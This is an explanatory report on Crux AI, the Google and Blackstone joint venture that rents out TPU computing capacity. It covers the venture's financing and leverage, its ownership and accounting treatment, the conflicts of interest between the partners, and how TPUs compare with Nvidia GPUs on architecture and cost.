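# The Google and Blackstone TPU cloud venture (Crux AI)

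## What Google and Blackstone announced

Crux AI is an American company that plans to rent out computing power from AI chips designed by Google. Google and the investment firm Blackstone announced the joint venture on May 18, 2026, before it had a public name. Blackstone committed an initial $5 billion, and the partners expect the first 500 megawatts of data center capacity to come online in 2027.

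The partners have published little about the venture's finances beyond one press release. The reported figures for the total investment and the company's bank loan both come from anonymous sources, which makes them less reliable than the announced figures. Headlines often present the two kinds of figures together.

### The chips and the trade in renting them

A TPU, or tensor processing unit, is Google's chip for training and running AI models. According to Blackstone's press release (2026), Google has had TPUs in production for more than a decade. Google uses them for Gemini, its family of AI models, and outside users include AI labs and financial firms.

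Most AI computing outside Google runs on GPUs, or graphics processing units. Nvidia, the main seller, supplies them to many kinds of buyers, who install them where they like. Until recently, Google kept most of its TPUs for its own services, according to an article on the website of the crypto exchange MEXC. Outside customers generally rented them through Google Cloud, the division that sells computing to businesses. In the spring of 2026, Google told investors that it would supply TPUs to a small group of customers for use in their own data centers, according to *Crux AI будет строить ИИ ЦОД и продавать Google TPU всем желающим* (2026), an article on the Russian trade site ServerNews. The venture with Blackstone adds another option, renting TPUs from a company other than Google.

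The new company will sell what the industry calls compute-as-a service. Customers rent the use of chips at a price that includes power, networking and operating staff. Without such a service, an AI developer would have to buy the chips, find a building with a large enough grid connection, install cooling and networking, and hire staff before it could start training its first model. The provider pays for this work up front and recovers the cost from customers over the following years, and most of the venture's financial risk comes from that delay.

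Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips and the data center capacity around them. The term distinguishes them from the general-purpose clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out chips alongside storage, databases and many other services. *Crusoe* (Matsumoto, 2025), a profile of one neocloud, defines the term as a cloud provider that specializes in GPUs, which was a fair description of the market at the time. Nvidia is the largest supplier to the better-known neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, and a key investor in all three, The Information reported. The Google and Blackstone venture falls outside Matsumoto's definition because it will rent out TPUs, but the press has still called it a neocloud. That wider meaning is more useful here because the venture will compete with GPU neoclouds for the same customers.

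### The terms of May 18

Blackstone is an alternative asset manager. It invests money for institutions and individuals, mostly in assets other than listed shares and bonds, such as buildings, private companies, loans and infrastructure. It manages more than $1.3 trillion and describes itself as the largest provider of data centers in the world. Much of that position comes from acquisitions. According to MEXC, Blackstone bought the data center companies QTS in 2021 and AirTrunk in 2024. MEXC also cites the Wall Street Journal as reporting that Blackstone holds stakes in CoreWeave and in the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI. The new venture will compete with CoreWeave, and Anthropic and OpenAI might become its customers.

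Blackstone is contributing an initial $5 billion of equity from funds it manages. Equity is owners' money, which takes the first losses and is paid back only after every lender. Google will supply software, services and hardware, including the TPUs. The release doesn't give a price for what Google supplies, mention any cash from Google, or state how the partners divide the ownership. Bloomberg reported that Blackstone would hold the majority.

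Blackstone committed an initial $5 billion to the new company, which may draw on the money in stages as bills arrive. The word "initial" leaves room for Blackstone to add more later. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google и Blackstone запустили Crux AI*, wrote in September that Blackstone had already invested the $5 billion, but the release describes only a commitment. CRN's *Google-Blackstone New AI TPU Company* described the sum as an investment in Google, but the money goes into the new company.

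The release gives the venture's size in megawatts, the usual measure of the electrical power available to a data center. The first stage, at 500 megawatts, would be a little over 40% of the size of the complex that Crusoe was building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, which Matsumoto puts at 1.2 gigawatts. Power is a convenient measure because it is often the scarcest thing a data center needs and because it stays fixed while the equipment changes. But it is a poor guide to how much computing a customer gets, which depends on which chips the operator installs, how much electricity each one draws and how much goes to cooling.

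### What the $5 billion pays for

The announcement is easily read as giving a price of $5 billion for 500 megawatts, partly because Blackstone's subheading refers to an "equity commitment to bring 500 MW of capacity online in 2027". Campbell reads it this way in *Inside Blackstone’s Bid to Rule Over AI Financing*, which describes Blackstone as promising to spend $5 billion to buy 500 megawatts' worth of TPUs.

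The $5 billion is only the owners' share of the investment. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Blackstone to Create AI Cloud Firm With In-House Chips* (2026) reports a total of $25 billion including leverage, or borrowed money, citing one unnamed person familiar with the matter. The aggregator Particle News, which credits the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg, says the financing could reach roughly that amount. Neither partner gave the total in the release.

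If the $25 billion figure is right, subtracting the $5 billion of equity leaves $20 billion of debt, or four borrowed dollars for every dollar from the owners. If the $25 billion also covers only the first 500 megawatts, which is an assumption and not part of the announced terms, the cost is $50 million per megawatt. Using the $5 billion of equity as the total cost would give $10 million per megawatt, one-fifth of that amount.

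At this ratio, leverage magnifies both the owners' gains and their losses, which makes it attractive but dangerous. Ignoring interest, if everything the company has bought for $25 billion rose in value by 10%, the lenders would still be owed $20 billion. The whole $2.5 billion gain would go to the owners, raising their stake from $5 billion to $7.5 billion. A fall of 10% would halve the owners' stake, and a fall of 20% would wipe it out before the lenders lost anything. Computer chips lose value as newer ones appear, so a fall of that size is ordinary over a few years. The owners are relying on customers' payments to come in faster than the chips lose value.

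### "In 2027" and "by 2027"

Blackstone wrote that the company "expects to bring the first 500 MW of capacity online in 2027", which gives it until December 31 of that year. Several reports, including those from Bloomberg Law and CRN, gave the goal as 500 megawatts "by 2027". Read strictly, that sets a deadline at the start of the year, so someone who finds nothing running in January 2027 could wrongly conclude that the venture has missed its target.

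In September, amid news of delays at several sites, the company's chief executive repeated the release's 2027 target for the 500 megawatts, according to *谷歌黑石AI数据中心延误 供应链短缺考验扩张* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 中财网. The release uses the word "expects", which is weaker than a promise, and Blackstone did not specify whether the capacity would arrive all at once or in stages during the year. The company would meet the target if it opened 100 megawatts in June 2027 and the rest in December, but it would earn far less revenue that year than if it had opened everything in January.

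### From Project Braid to Crux AI

For its first months, Crux AI went by provisional names, which are useful when searching for older coverage. The Stack, a technology news site, called it "TPU Co." when reporting that the partners had advertised for a chief operating officer and a chief technical officer. The partners said the venture was meant for "hyperscalers" (the handful of companies that run the largest data centers), leading AI labs, "sovereign customers" (generally governments) and other large enterprises. The Star's *Data centre backlash slows new cloud venture* (2026), published on September 10, reported that the venture was called Project Braid internally. By the same day, the name Crux AI had appeared in a Chinese market brief on the delays, 格隆汇's *谷歌黑石投资的CruxAI 数据中心项目延期* (2026).

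Blackstone named Benjamin Treynor Sloss chief executive in the original announcement. He had been at Google since 2003 and was its chief program officer, according to CRN. The Stack credits him with founding site reliability engineering there, the practice of having software engineers keep large computer services running and automate as much of that work as they can. His experience is therefore in operating the kind of machines the new company will rent out, and he would need other people to raise debt and buy land.

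The trade publication Datacenter Dynamics reported in September that the venture had taken the name Crux AI and hired Alan Duong. According to ServerNews, which relayed that report, Duong spent more than 12 years at Meta and rose to vice president in charge of data center infrastructure. At Crux AI he heads development, from finding sites with real access to power through design and construction to handing over the finished building. In mid-September, four months after the announcement, the company still had 17 other jobs open, including head of data center operations, lead procurement negotiator and vice president for capital markets.

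In May, Blackstone mentioned only plans to "scale significantly over time". The September reports gave a goal of 2 gigawatts, four times the capacity of the first stage, but no date for reaching it.

### The position in December 2026

Crux AI has no capacity online yet but says it is on track for 2027, according to Faisal's (2026) December 1 account of Bloomberg's reporting, *Blackstone-Backed Crux AI Seeks to Raise Its Google TPU Loan*. It has a $22 billion bank loan, already more than the $20 billion of debt implied by the May total, and has asked its banks for up to $29 billion. Meta is close to signing a five-year lease for about 375 megawatts, according to Faisal (2026), in *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs*, but the two companies were still negotiating terms in early December.

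## Setting up the company: ownership, supply and control

Crux AI depends on Blackstone for its capital and on Google for the chips that make up nearly everything it will rent out. Blackstone has the larger share, according to reports in May, including The Next Web's *Blackstone takes the majority position in Google’s new TPU cloud*. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has since confirmed in its third-quarter report that Crux AI is a joint venture in which Google holds a minority stake, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*.

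Alphabet also disclosed a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, which it counts in its revenue backlog. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter defines backlog as customer commitments that have yet to become revenue, and excludes contracts that customers can cancel. Crux AI is therefore bound to buy. The contract is worth more than three times Blackstone's initial $5 billion and about two-thirds of the reported $25 billion total. Assuming it covers only the first 500 megawatts, Google will receive $33.6 million per megawatt.

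A majority owner normally appoints most of the board and, through it, the managers. Blackstone, the majority owner, named the chief executive, though it chose a longtime Google executive. A minority owner can also have considerable power under the joint venture agreement. These agreements usually list decisions that need both owners' consent, such as selling the company, and some include the annual budget. A veto over the budget would give Google much more power than its share of the equity suggests.

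The partners have not published the agreement between them. The missing terms include:

- The exact stakes. A split of 51 to 49 and a split of 90 to 10 both make Blackstone the majority owner, but they would give Google very different incentives.
- Board seats and vetoes.
- The price of the chips, and whether it falls when a newer generation appears.
- Exclusivity, in both directions. Crux AI may or may not be free to buy Nvidia's chips. Google is evidently free to supply at least one rival, because Oracle said in October that it would rent out TPUs, as Parekh (2026), in *AI: Google’s TPU Moment*, noted.
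- Exit terms: when each partner may sell its stake, to whom, and whether Google must go on supplying chips after it has sold.

### Why Google would share the business

Google could have built 500 megawatts alone, because the venture's reported total is about an eighth of what Alphabet plans to spend on property and equipment in 2026. Alphabet raised that forecast in July from between $180 billion and $190 billion to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It kept the new range when it reported third-quarter results. Alphabet spent $132.0 billion in the first nine months, leaving $63 billion to $73 billion for the fourth quarter, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026).

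Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter came to $51.4 billion, or 121% of operating cash flow. Free cash flow, the cash left over after capital spending, was minus $9.1 billion, the second negative quarter in a row. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares in those three months. It held $242.5 billion of cash and marketable securities at the end of June, so it is in no danger of running out. But investors watch free cash flow, and Alphabet can avoid reducing it by having someone else pay for a data center.

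Bloomberg reported in September, in an article carried by The Star, that Google formed the venture to limit the direct costs of its AI buildout, and that the arrangement would move some spending and risk off its balance sheet. The Next Web had interpreted the structure the same way in May, adding that Google keeps the chip supply and the profit margin that comes with it. Google explained the venture differently in the announcement, where Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, spoke of meeting growing demand for TPUs and giving customers more options.

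Borrowing through the new company would normally cost more than borrowing through Alphabet, because the company has no track record and so much debt. The dollar notes that Alphabet issued in the first half of 2026 carry average interest of 4.80%. Blackstone will also want a return for its funds. Google is in effect giving up part of the profit from renting out the chips so that it doesn't have to pay for them, and so that others bear most of the loss if customers don't come. This makes sense if Google thinks the rental business is riskier, or less profitable, than making the chips.

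Google may be shorter of computing capacity than of money. "We're still in a supply-constrained environment," Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, told analysts on the July earnings call. Management also said it would use other companies' capacity as a bridge for large customers, at a high short-term cost, according to the Chinese summary of the call in StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Google therefore has good reason to welcome a partner with experience in energy and data centers. It also wants its chips in more places to build a hardware ecosystem that can rival Nvidia's.

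### Whether Google must put Crux AI on its books

Setting up a separate company doesn't by itself move anything off Google's balance sheet. If US accounting rules treat Google as controlling Crux AI, Google must consolidate it, which means adding all of Crux AI's chips, revenue and debt to its own accounts. Accountants must first apply a separate test for variable interest entities, which are companies where votes are a poor guide to control. For other companies, the owner of most of the votes consolidates.

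A company is a variable interest entity if its owners have put in too little equity for it to finance itself without further support, or if the owners as a group lack the usual rights and risks of ownership. Under the rules, equity below 10% of assets is presumed to be too little, but equity above 10% is not automatically enough. Crux AI's $5 billion in equity is 20% of the reported $25 billion total. It would be about 15% if the company borrowed the full $29 billion it has asked for and Blackstone added no more equity. A start-up with that much debt and no revenue could well be a variable interest entity. Alphabet already classifies many of its partners this way, including some private companies it invests in and some data center companies whose obligations it guarantees.

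Even if Crux AI is a variable interest entity, Google would have to consolidate it only if Google is its "primary beneficiary". To qualify, Google would need both power over the activities that most affect Crux AI's results and exposure to gains or losses that could be significant to it.

Power is hard to judge from outside the company. For a company that rents out chips, the activities that matter most are probably buying the chips, raising the debt, choosing sites and signing customers. If a board that Blackstone controls decides these things, Google lacks power. A Google veto over the annual budget or the choice of chief executive would give it a share in running the business, whereas a veto over bankruptcy or a sale of the company would only protect its investment and leave control with the majority. If every major decision needs the agreement of both owners, neither has power alone,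 and generally neither consolidates the company.

Exposure is easier to judge than power. A stake of 20% or 30% in a company of this size would almost certainly count as significant, but exposure without power isn't enough. If Crux AI is not a variable interest entity, the ordinary voting test would apply, and Blackstone would be the controlling party.

Blackstone's accounts may not show the debt either. The $5 billion comes from funds that Blackstone manages, and investment funds generally report a company they own as a single investment at its estimated value, without including its debt separately. Crux AI's loan of $22 billion or more could therefore appear only on its own balance sheet.

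Google would most likely report its stake in one line. Alphabet uses the equity method for private companies that it influences significantly but does not control, and under US rules an investor with about 20% or more of the votes is presumed to have such influence. Under this method, the stake is first recorded at cost, then rises or falls with Google's share of Crux AI's profits and losses. If Google owned 30% and Crux AI lost $1 billion in its first year, Google would report a $300 million loss below its operating profit and none of Crux AI's debt. If the stake were too small to give Google significant influence, Alphabet would normally hold it at cost and adjust the figure only after a comparable share sale or a lasting loss in value.

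Alphabet has recent examples of both consolidated and unconsolidated companies. In March it agreed to move GFiber, its home internet business, into a new company in exchange for $1.5 billion in cash, a $2.0 billion note and a 49.99% stake. It expects to treat the new company as an unconsolidated variable interest entity and will remove about $7.1 billion of property from its balance sheet. In the same month it bought Intersect, a renewable energy developer, for $5.9 billion. Intersect is also a variable interest entity, but Alphabet is its primary beneficiary, so Alphabet added Intersect's $5.1 billion of property and $1.2 billion of debt to its balance sheet. Crux AI looks much more like GFiber because it has an outside majority owner.

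Google could still take back some of the risk through backstops, which are promises to pay a lender or landlord if the borrower or tenant does not. Alphabet's backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment reached $98.5 billion in the third-quarter report, as Rijo found, up from $51.4 billion at the end of June. Very little of this appears as a liability on its balance sheet. In June Alphabet had promised up to $43.8 billion for data centers and recorded the estimated cost of those promises as $815 million. If Google has given such a promise to Crux AI's landlords or banks, the balance sheet would show only a small part of the risk.

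### Booking the profit on the chips

The structure also affects when Google can report a profit. When Google installs a TPU in its own data center, it counts the cost as capital spending and spreads it over the years of use. Alphabet holds a TPU meant for sale as inventory until control passes to the buyer, and then generally records the hardware revenue at once. It records revenue from installation, support and extended warranties over time.

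Alphabet first recorded revenue from these sales in the second quarter of 2026. Rijo reported that the company's inventory, mainly TPU systems and consumer devices, rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September. On the July call, management said that only a small part of the TPU sales revenue would arrive in 2026 and much more in 2027, when Crux AI plans to open.

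Under the equity method, when Google sells to a company it partly owns, it must hold back its own share of the profit, because it is partly selling to itself. It releases that profit as the buyer uses up the goods. Suppose Google owns 30% of Crux AI and sells it $10 billion of chips that cost $6 billion to make. Google could report $2.8 billion of the $4 billion profit immediately and would hold back $1.2 billion. If Crux AI spread the cost of the chips evenly over five years, Google would release $240 million a year.

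If Google had to consolidate Crux AI, its accounts would not include the chip sale. Google would record the chips at their $6 billion cost and recognize revenue only as outside customers paid rent.

The smaller Google's stake, the more profit it can report early. Estimates of demand for TPUs should separate sales to Crux AI from sales to unrelated buyers, because Crux AI is buying largely with borrowed money and has not yet earned anything from the chips. US companies must disclose material dealings with related parties, including companies in which they hold an equity-method stake, which may be why Alphabet named Crux AI in its October filing.

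### What Blackstone wants

Blackstone earns fees and a share of the profits for managing other people's money, so it gains from finding places to invest very large sums. Jon Gray, its president, called AI infrastructure "a generational opportunity to invest capital at scale". If the venture failed, investors in Blackstone's funds would bear most of the loss, though Blackstone would lose future income and some of its reputation.

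Blackstone's part in the deal is run by Blackstone N1 (BXN1), a unit led by Jas Khaira. In the announcement, Khaira said that capital alone does not build companies of this kind, and described TPUs as the sort of platform that BXN1 was set up to back. His point about capital is fair. Plenty of investors can finance a building full of Nvidia chips, and several neoclouds already run them, so a newcomer would have little to set it apart. Far fewer companies can offer TPUs on a large scale, and Google decides which ones.

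Campbell reported in September that Blackstone expected to buy far more TPUs than it had planned in May. In *AI算力投资再加码，黑石据称准备大幅提高谷歌TPU采购量*, 李 cited one unnamed person who said that Blackstone was seeking additional purchases of several times the original amount. Blackstone declined to comment on quantities. If "several" meant three, the extra chips would need 1,500 megawatts on top of the first 500. That would match the 2-gigawatt goal in other September reports, but three is only a guess.

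Crux AI's request in November for a larger loan, which Faisal says would pay for more TPUs, also suggests this. But the increase is only about 30%, which would not buy several times as many chips. A purchase on that scale would need further loans and probably more equity.

### Google as supplier, shareholder and competitor

Google is Crux AI's chip supplier and a shareholder, and it competes for the same customers through Google Cloud. A high chip price benefits Google as a supplier but reduces the profits it gains from as a shareholder.

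Google's shareholding does little to discourage it from charging Crux AI more. Suppose again that Google owns 30% of Crux AI, and that it raises the price of an order by $1 billion. It gains $1 billion on the sale and loses $300 million through its stake, which leaves it $700 million better off before tax. Google faces a similar choice over where customers rent. It keeps all the profit when a customer rents from Google Cloud, whereas on a Crux AI rental it would get its margin on the chips and 30% of what Crux AI earns.

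Meta is negotiating its lease with Crux AI while also close to a separate agreement with Google Cloud for computing capacity. Faisal reports that each deal could be worth tens of billions of dollars. Meta may just want all the capacity it can get, but if Google Cloud's negotiators learned what Crux AI was charging, they would know what price to beat.

The partners respond that demand exceeds what one seller can serve. Gray described the demand for computing as unprecedented, and Kurian presented the venture as a way to meet it. Alphabet's results support them for now. Google Cloud's revenue rose 82% in the second quarter, and in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Alphabet's chief executive, Pichai (2026), attributed the growth to strong demand for AI infrastructure and AI solutions. Alphabet's total backlog then grew from $519.5 billion at the end of June to $567.7 billion at the end of September.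 With that many orders to fill, Alphabet loses little when a customer goes elsewhere. However, the backlog is only partly independent evidence, because it includes the contract with Crux AI. If that contract was new in the third quarter, it accounted for about a third of the increase.

The shortage of computing capacity gives Crux AI plenty of potential customers but makes chips hard to get. According to StatementDog, management said on the July call that TPUs go first to Google's own frontier AI work, and that it then balances internal needs against outside demand. The Next Web reported in May that Google's own researchers, including teams at its AI lab DeepMind, were queueing for the computing capacity that Google was selling to others. Crux AI competes with Google for chips while the shortage lasts and will compete with Google Cloud for customers if it ends, and it will have to repay its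 loan in either case.

Blackstone also has conflicts of interest. It owns data center companies that could become Crux AI's landlords, and it would gain more than Google from a high rent. Its reported stakes in CoreWeave, Anthropic and OpenAI create further conflicts.

### Contract terms that would protect Crux AI

Delivery probably matters most, because Crux AI owes interest on the money it has drawn whether or not the chips arrive. It would want fixed delivery dates, with payments from Google for lateness. It would also want Google to agree that, in a shortage, it will cut deliveries to Crux AI by no more than it cuts supplies to Google Cloud. If Google promised only "reasonable efforts", it could supply itself first.

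The usual protection on price is a most-favored-customer clause, which would stop Google from charging Crux AI more than it charges other buyers for similar orders. The clause would not protect Crux AI against Google Cloud, which gets its chips at cost. Google could keep the chip price high and cut Google Cloud's rental prices, leaving Crux AI with no margin. A clause linking the price of new chips to Google Cloud's rental prices would make that tactic expensive for Google.

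Neither clause helps with chips that Crux AI has already bought. Alphabet says some customers' contracts include options it accounts for as rights of return. A right to return chips, or a promise from Google to buy them back at a set price, would shift some of the chips' loss in value to Google.

After delivery, Crux AI also needs software updates and technical support from Google for as long as it rents the chips out, so Google should be required to keep providing them even if it sells its stake. Directors appointed by Google should not vote on contracts with Google or see the prices that Crux AI offers customers. The same rule should apply to Blackstone's directors when Crux AI rents a building from a company that Blackstone owns.

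The banks that lent Crux AI $22 billion presumably read the supply contract first, which is some reason to think it contains protections of this kind. Outsiders can test for one of them, equal access to new TPUs, by comparing dates. If Google Cloud rents out a new generation many months before Crux AI receives any, Crux AI either has no right to equal access or has chosen not to use it.

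## Choosing the chips: how TPUs work and what runs on them

Crux AI's customers will rent TPUs, chips that Google designed mainly to multiply matrices, or tables of numbers, very fast. A neural network stores what it has learned in large matrices of numbers called weights, and it handles a question by multiplying its inputs by one matrix after another. GPUs can multiply matrices too, but they also do other work, such as drawing graphics and simulating physics. Whether a TPU is the better chip to rent depends on which model the customer runs and how much work goes into the software.

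### A multiplication inside the chip

Modern chips can multiply numbers faster than they can fetch them from memory, so a TPU uses each number many times after fetching it. Its matrix unit is a systolic array, a grid of simple cells that each hold one weight. Inputs enter at the left edge and move one cell to the right at each step. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its weight, adds the result to a running total from the cell above, and passes the new total down. The finished totals come out at the bottom.

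In an example grid of two rows and two columns, the top row holds the weights 1 and 2, and the bottom row holds 3 and 4. The inputs are two pairs of numbers, first 5 and 6, then 7 and 8. The first number of each pair enters the top row, and the second enters the bottom row one step later, when the total from the top row arrives.

| Step | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
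|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 7 × 1 = 7 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 + 6 × 3 = 23 | |
| 3 | | 7 × 2 = 14 | 7 + 8 × 3 = 31 | 10 + 6 × 4 = 34 |
| 4 | | | | 14 + 8 × 4 = 46 |

The first pair gives 23 and 34, and the second gives 31 and 46. The grid read eight numbers from memory (four weights and four inputs) to do eight multiplications. A chip that fetched both numbers for every multiplication would have needed 16 reads. According to Google Cloud's product page *Tensor Processing Units*, the running totals also stay inside the grid, which further reduces memory access.

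The saving grows with the size of the grid. Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, has grids of 256 by 256 cells, so each input is read once and used in 256 multiplications. Such a grid can do 65,536 multiplications at every tick of the chip's clock, according to *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026).

A large grid is fast only when it is full. If a matrix is narrower than the grid, the software fills the gap with zeros, and the cells holding them do no useful work. This often affects attention, the step in which a language model works out which earlier words matter for the next one. Attention splits its numbers into groups called heads. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, each head is 128 numbers wide, half the width of Ironwood's grid, so the attention multiplications can use at most 50% of the grid. OpenAI's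 gpt-oss models have heads 64 numbers wide, so they can use at most 25%. GPUs work on much smaller blocks, and Ibarra and colleagues write that a width of 64 loses almost no performance on Nvidia's chips. Many developers designed their models on GPUs and had no reason to avoid that width.

### Joining chips into pods

The largest models don't fit on one chip. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion weights, needs about 397 gigabytes of memory to store them at one byte each, plus more for working data. The TPU 8i, Google's new chip for running models, has 288 gigabytes.

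Google therefore joins chips into pods over its own network, the Inter-Chip Interconnect, which bypasses the host computers. In an Ironwood pod, each chip has direct links to six neighbors, two in each dimension of a three-dimensional grid. The links wrap around at the edges to form a 3D torus, so a message that leaves on one side re-enters on the opposite side. A cube of 64 chips fills one rack, and optical switches, which redirect light with mirrors, connect the cubes into pods of up to 9,216 chips.

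The optical switches let a rental company divide a pod into slices of any size or shape, as ServeTheHome reported from Google's slides at the Hot Chips conference. When a chip fails, the system replaces it with a spare and resumes from the last saved state. The customer keeps the slice but loses the work done since that save.

During training, each chip typically calculates corrections to the weights from its own share of the data, and the chips must combine their corrections before the next step. A slow link delays them all. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* lists connection speeds for the TPU 8t, the new training chip, of 19.2 terabits per second within its pod and 0.4 terabits per second to the network outside. Because the connection within the pod is 48 times faster, customers have good reason to keep work that requires chips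 to exchange data often inside one pod.

Serving a model to users, called inference, makes different demands. Many large models are now mixtures of experts, which send each piece of text to a few specialized parts of the model. Those parts may be on any chip in the slice, and each transfer between chips adds to the user's wait. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, calculate the longest route in a torus of 1,024 chips measuring 8 by 8 by 16. Because the links wrap around, the farthest chip is half the length of each ring away, or 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops.

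For the 8i, Google replaced the torus with a layout called Boardfly. Four chips form a board, eight boards form a group, and direct optical links connect up to 36 groups. A message between any two chips takes at most seven hops. Google says the layout cuts delays by up to 50% for work that requires heavy communication between chips. In Nvidia's NVL72 system, any GPU can reach any other in a single hop, but the system connects only 72 GPUs.

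### The four TPUs of 2026

Google announced the 8t and 8i in April 2026 and two variants, the 8tx and 8i Max, on November 9. The table uses the following measures:

- High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor and holds the weights. Its bandwidth is the speed at which the processor can read it.
- On-chip memory is far smaller and faster.
- Peak speed is in petaflops, or quadrillions of operations per second, on 4-bit numbers. These are very rough numbers that save memory and time at some cost in accuracy.

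| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i | TPU 8tx | TPU 8i Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Training | Inference | Confidential inference | Inference on very long inputs |
| High-bandwidth memory | 216 GB | 288 GB | Not stated | Not stated |
| Memory bandwidth | 6,528 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s | Not stated | About 17,200 GB/s |
| On-chip memory | 128 MB | 384 MB | Not stated | 768 MB |
| Peak 4-bit speed | 12.6 petaflops | 10.1 petaflops | Not stated | About 20.2 petaflops |
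| Largest pod | 9,600 chips | 1,152 chips | Not stated | Not stated |
| Network | 3D torus | Boardfly | Boardfly | Not stated |

The 8t and 8i figures come from Gupta and Mugazambi, who work at Google. The 8i Max figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, which doubled the 8i figures because Google had not published full specifications for the 8i Max.

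The 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package and fits twice the silicon into the same rack space. Google built it for long context windows, which take a lot of memory to process. A context window is the amount of material a model can consider at once, and the industry standard for leading models is a million tokens, or about 1,500 pages, according to *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026).

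The 8tx uses the same silicon as the 8t but replaces Google's Arm-based host processors with AMD's. Ordinary systems encrypt data in storage and in transit but decrypt it for processing. The 8tx isolates the data and the model's weights during processing in a sealed area of the hardware. Google aims it at regulated companies and governments, and Crux AI's partners included governments among the customers they named in May.

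Google compares both chips with Ironwood, their predecessor. It claims that the 8t does up to 2.7 times as much large-model training per dollar, that the 8i does up to 80% more inference per dollar, and that both do up to twice as much work per watt. These are Google's own best-case figures.

Crux AI has not said which TPU model it will install. Faisal's account of the proposed Meta lease refers only to TPUs, without naming a model. In mid-November, Google Cloud still listed all four new chips as "coming soon", and Ironwood was the newest one generally available. The 8tx and 8i Max are due in 2027, according to Slashdot's *Google Unveils Two New Specialized AI Chips* (2026). Google says it has already committed all its current TPUs to customers.

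The 8t and 8i are therefore the most likely choices for sites that open in 2027, though a site that opens early in the year could plausibly start with Ironwood. Google says the 8t and 8i can each handle both training and inference, so choosing the wrong mix would make Crux AI's service less efficient, but the chips would still be usable. The chips becoming outdated is a bigger worry, because Google's chip unit used to release one processor every two years and released or announced four in 2026. That pace could reduce the resale value of whatever Crux AI buys.

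### How TPUs compare with Nvidia's chips

Chip for chip, Nvidia's hardware is more powerful. Tom's Hardware compared the 8t's 12.6 petaflops with the 35 petaflops Nvidia claims for training on its new Rubin chip, almost three times as many. Rubin also has more than three times the 8t's memory bandwidth. For inference, Nvidia claims 50 petaflops, about five times the 8i's figure and two and a half times the 8i Max's. All of these figures are the makers' own peak ratings.

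Customers care more about how much work they get per dollar. In September 2026, SemiAnalysis published the first independent inference tests of Ironwood, comparing it with Nvidia's B200 and B300, from the generation before Rubin. SemiAnalysis ran Qwen3.5 with 8-bit numbers on all three chips. Costs are per million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
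|---|---|---|---|
| Cost when each user gets 100 tokens per second | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Cost at a median response time of 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |
| Tokens per second per chip when each user gets 20 per second | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Average wait for the first token in that last test | 5.41 s | 3.75 s | 2.40 s |

In the slow, heavily loaded test in the last two rows, Ironwood produced about 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300, but users waited longer for answers to begin. Most of Ironwood's advantage comes from its lower price, since the Nvidia chips processed more tokens per second over most of the range.

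SemiAnalysis estimated the hourly costs with its own model, so their accuracy depends on that model. It put Google's own cost at $1.03 per chip-hour. The published ratios imply about $1.21 for an outside buyer, compared with roughly $1.73 for a B200 and $2.26 for a B300. If Crux AI pays about the same as that outside buyer, it has plenty of room to undercut GPU neoclouds but much less to compete with Google Cloud, whose chips cost 15% less per hour.

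The tests also gave Google some help. Google's engineers chose Qwen3.5 as the first model for the new software and spent hundreds of hours tuning it. Nvidia's chips were still cheaper in several cases:

- The B200 led at median response times of around 30 seconds.
- Nvidia led with 4-bit numbers, which Ironwood can't process directly. The 8t and 8i can.
- An NVL72 of newer GB300 chips did about 30% more work per dollar in the middle of the range. It used one group of chips to read prompts and another to write answers, a technique that Google hadn't finished making available to outsiders. That comparison used Google's internal costs, so at an outside buyer's costs Ironwood would have fared worse.

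The results are good evidence that TPUs can be cheaper than GPUs for a suitable model and users willing to wait. They cover only inference on one model, not training. SemiAnalysis forecasts that the 8i will compete with Rubin, but a fair test of Crux AI's position would compare the two chips at their actual rental prices.

If a site is limited to 500 megawatts, a chip that does twice the work per watt doubles the computing the site can sell. Google says its new chips do up to twice as much work per watt as its Ironwood chips, but that comparison doesn't help a customer choosing between Google and Nvidia.

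GPUs are more flexible than TPUs. They handle awkward model shapes better, run most existing AI software and can be rented from many more companies. One neocloud executive told The Information that when 99% of the market wants one thing, it is hard to ignore, even if that share might fall to 90%. TPU demand is growing from a smaller base. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026), by Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, reports nearly 100 TPU customers, including AI labs, trading firms, retailers and universities.

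### The software a customer needs

Developers rarely write instructions for a chip directly. They describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, and other software translates it for the hardware. On a TPU, that software is mainly XLA, a compiler developed at Google. Before the program runs, XLA examines a large part of it, combines steps, and plans when each chip will compute and when it will send data. JAX, Google's own framework, is designed to work with XLA.

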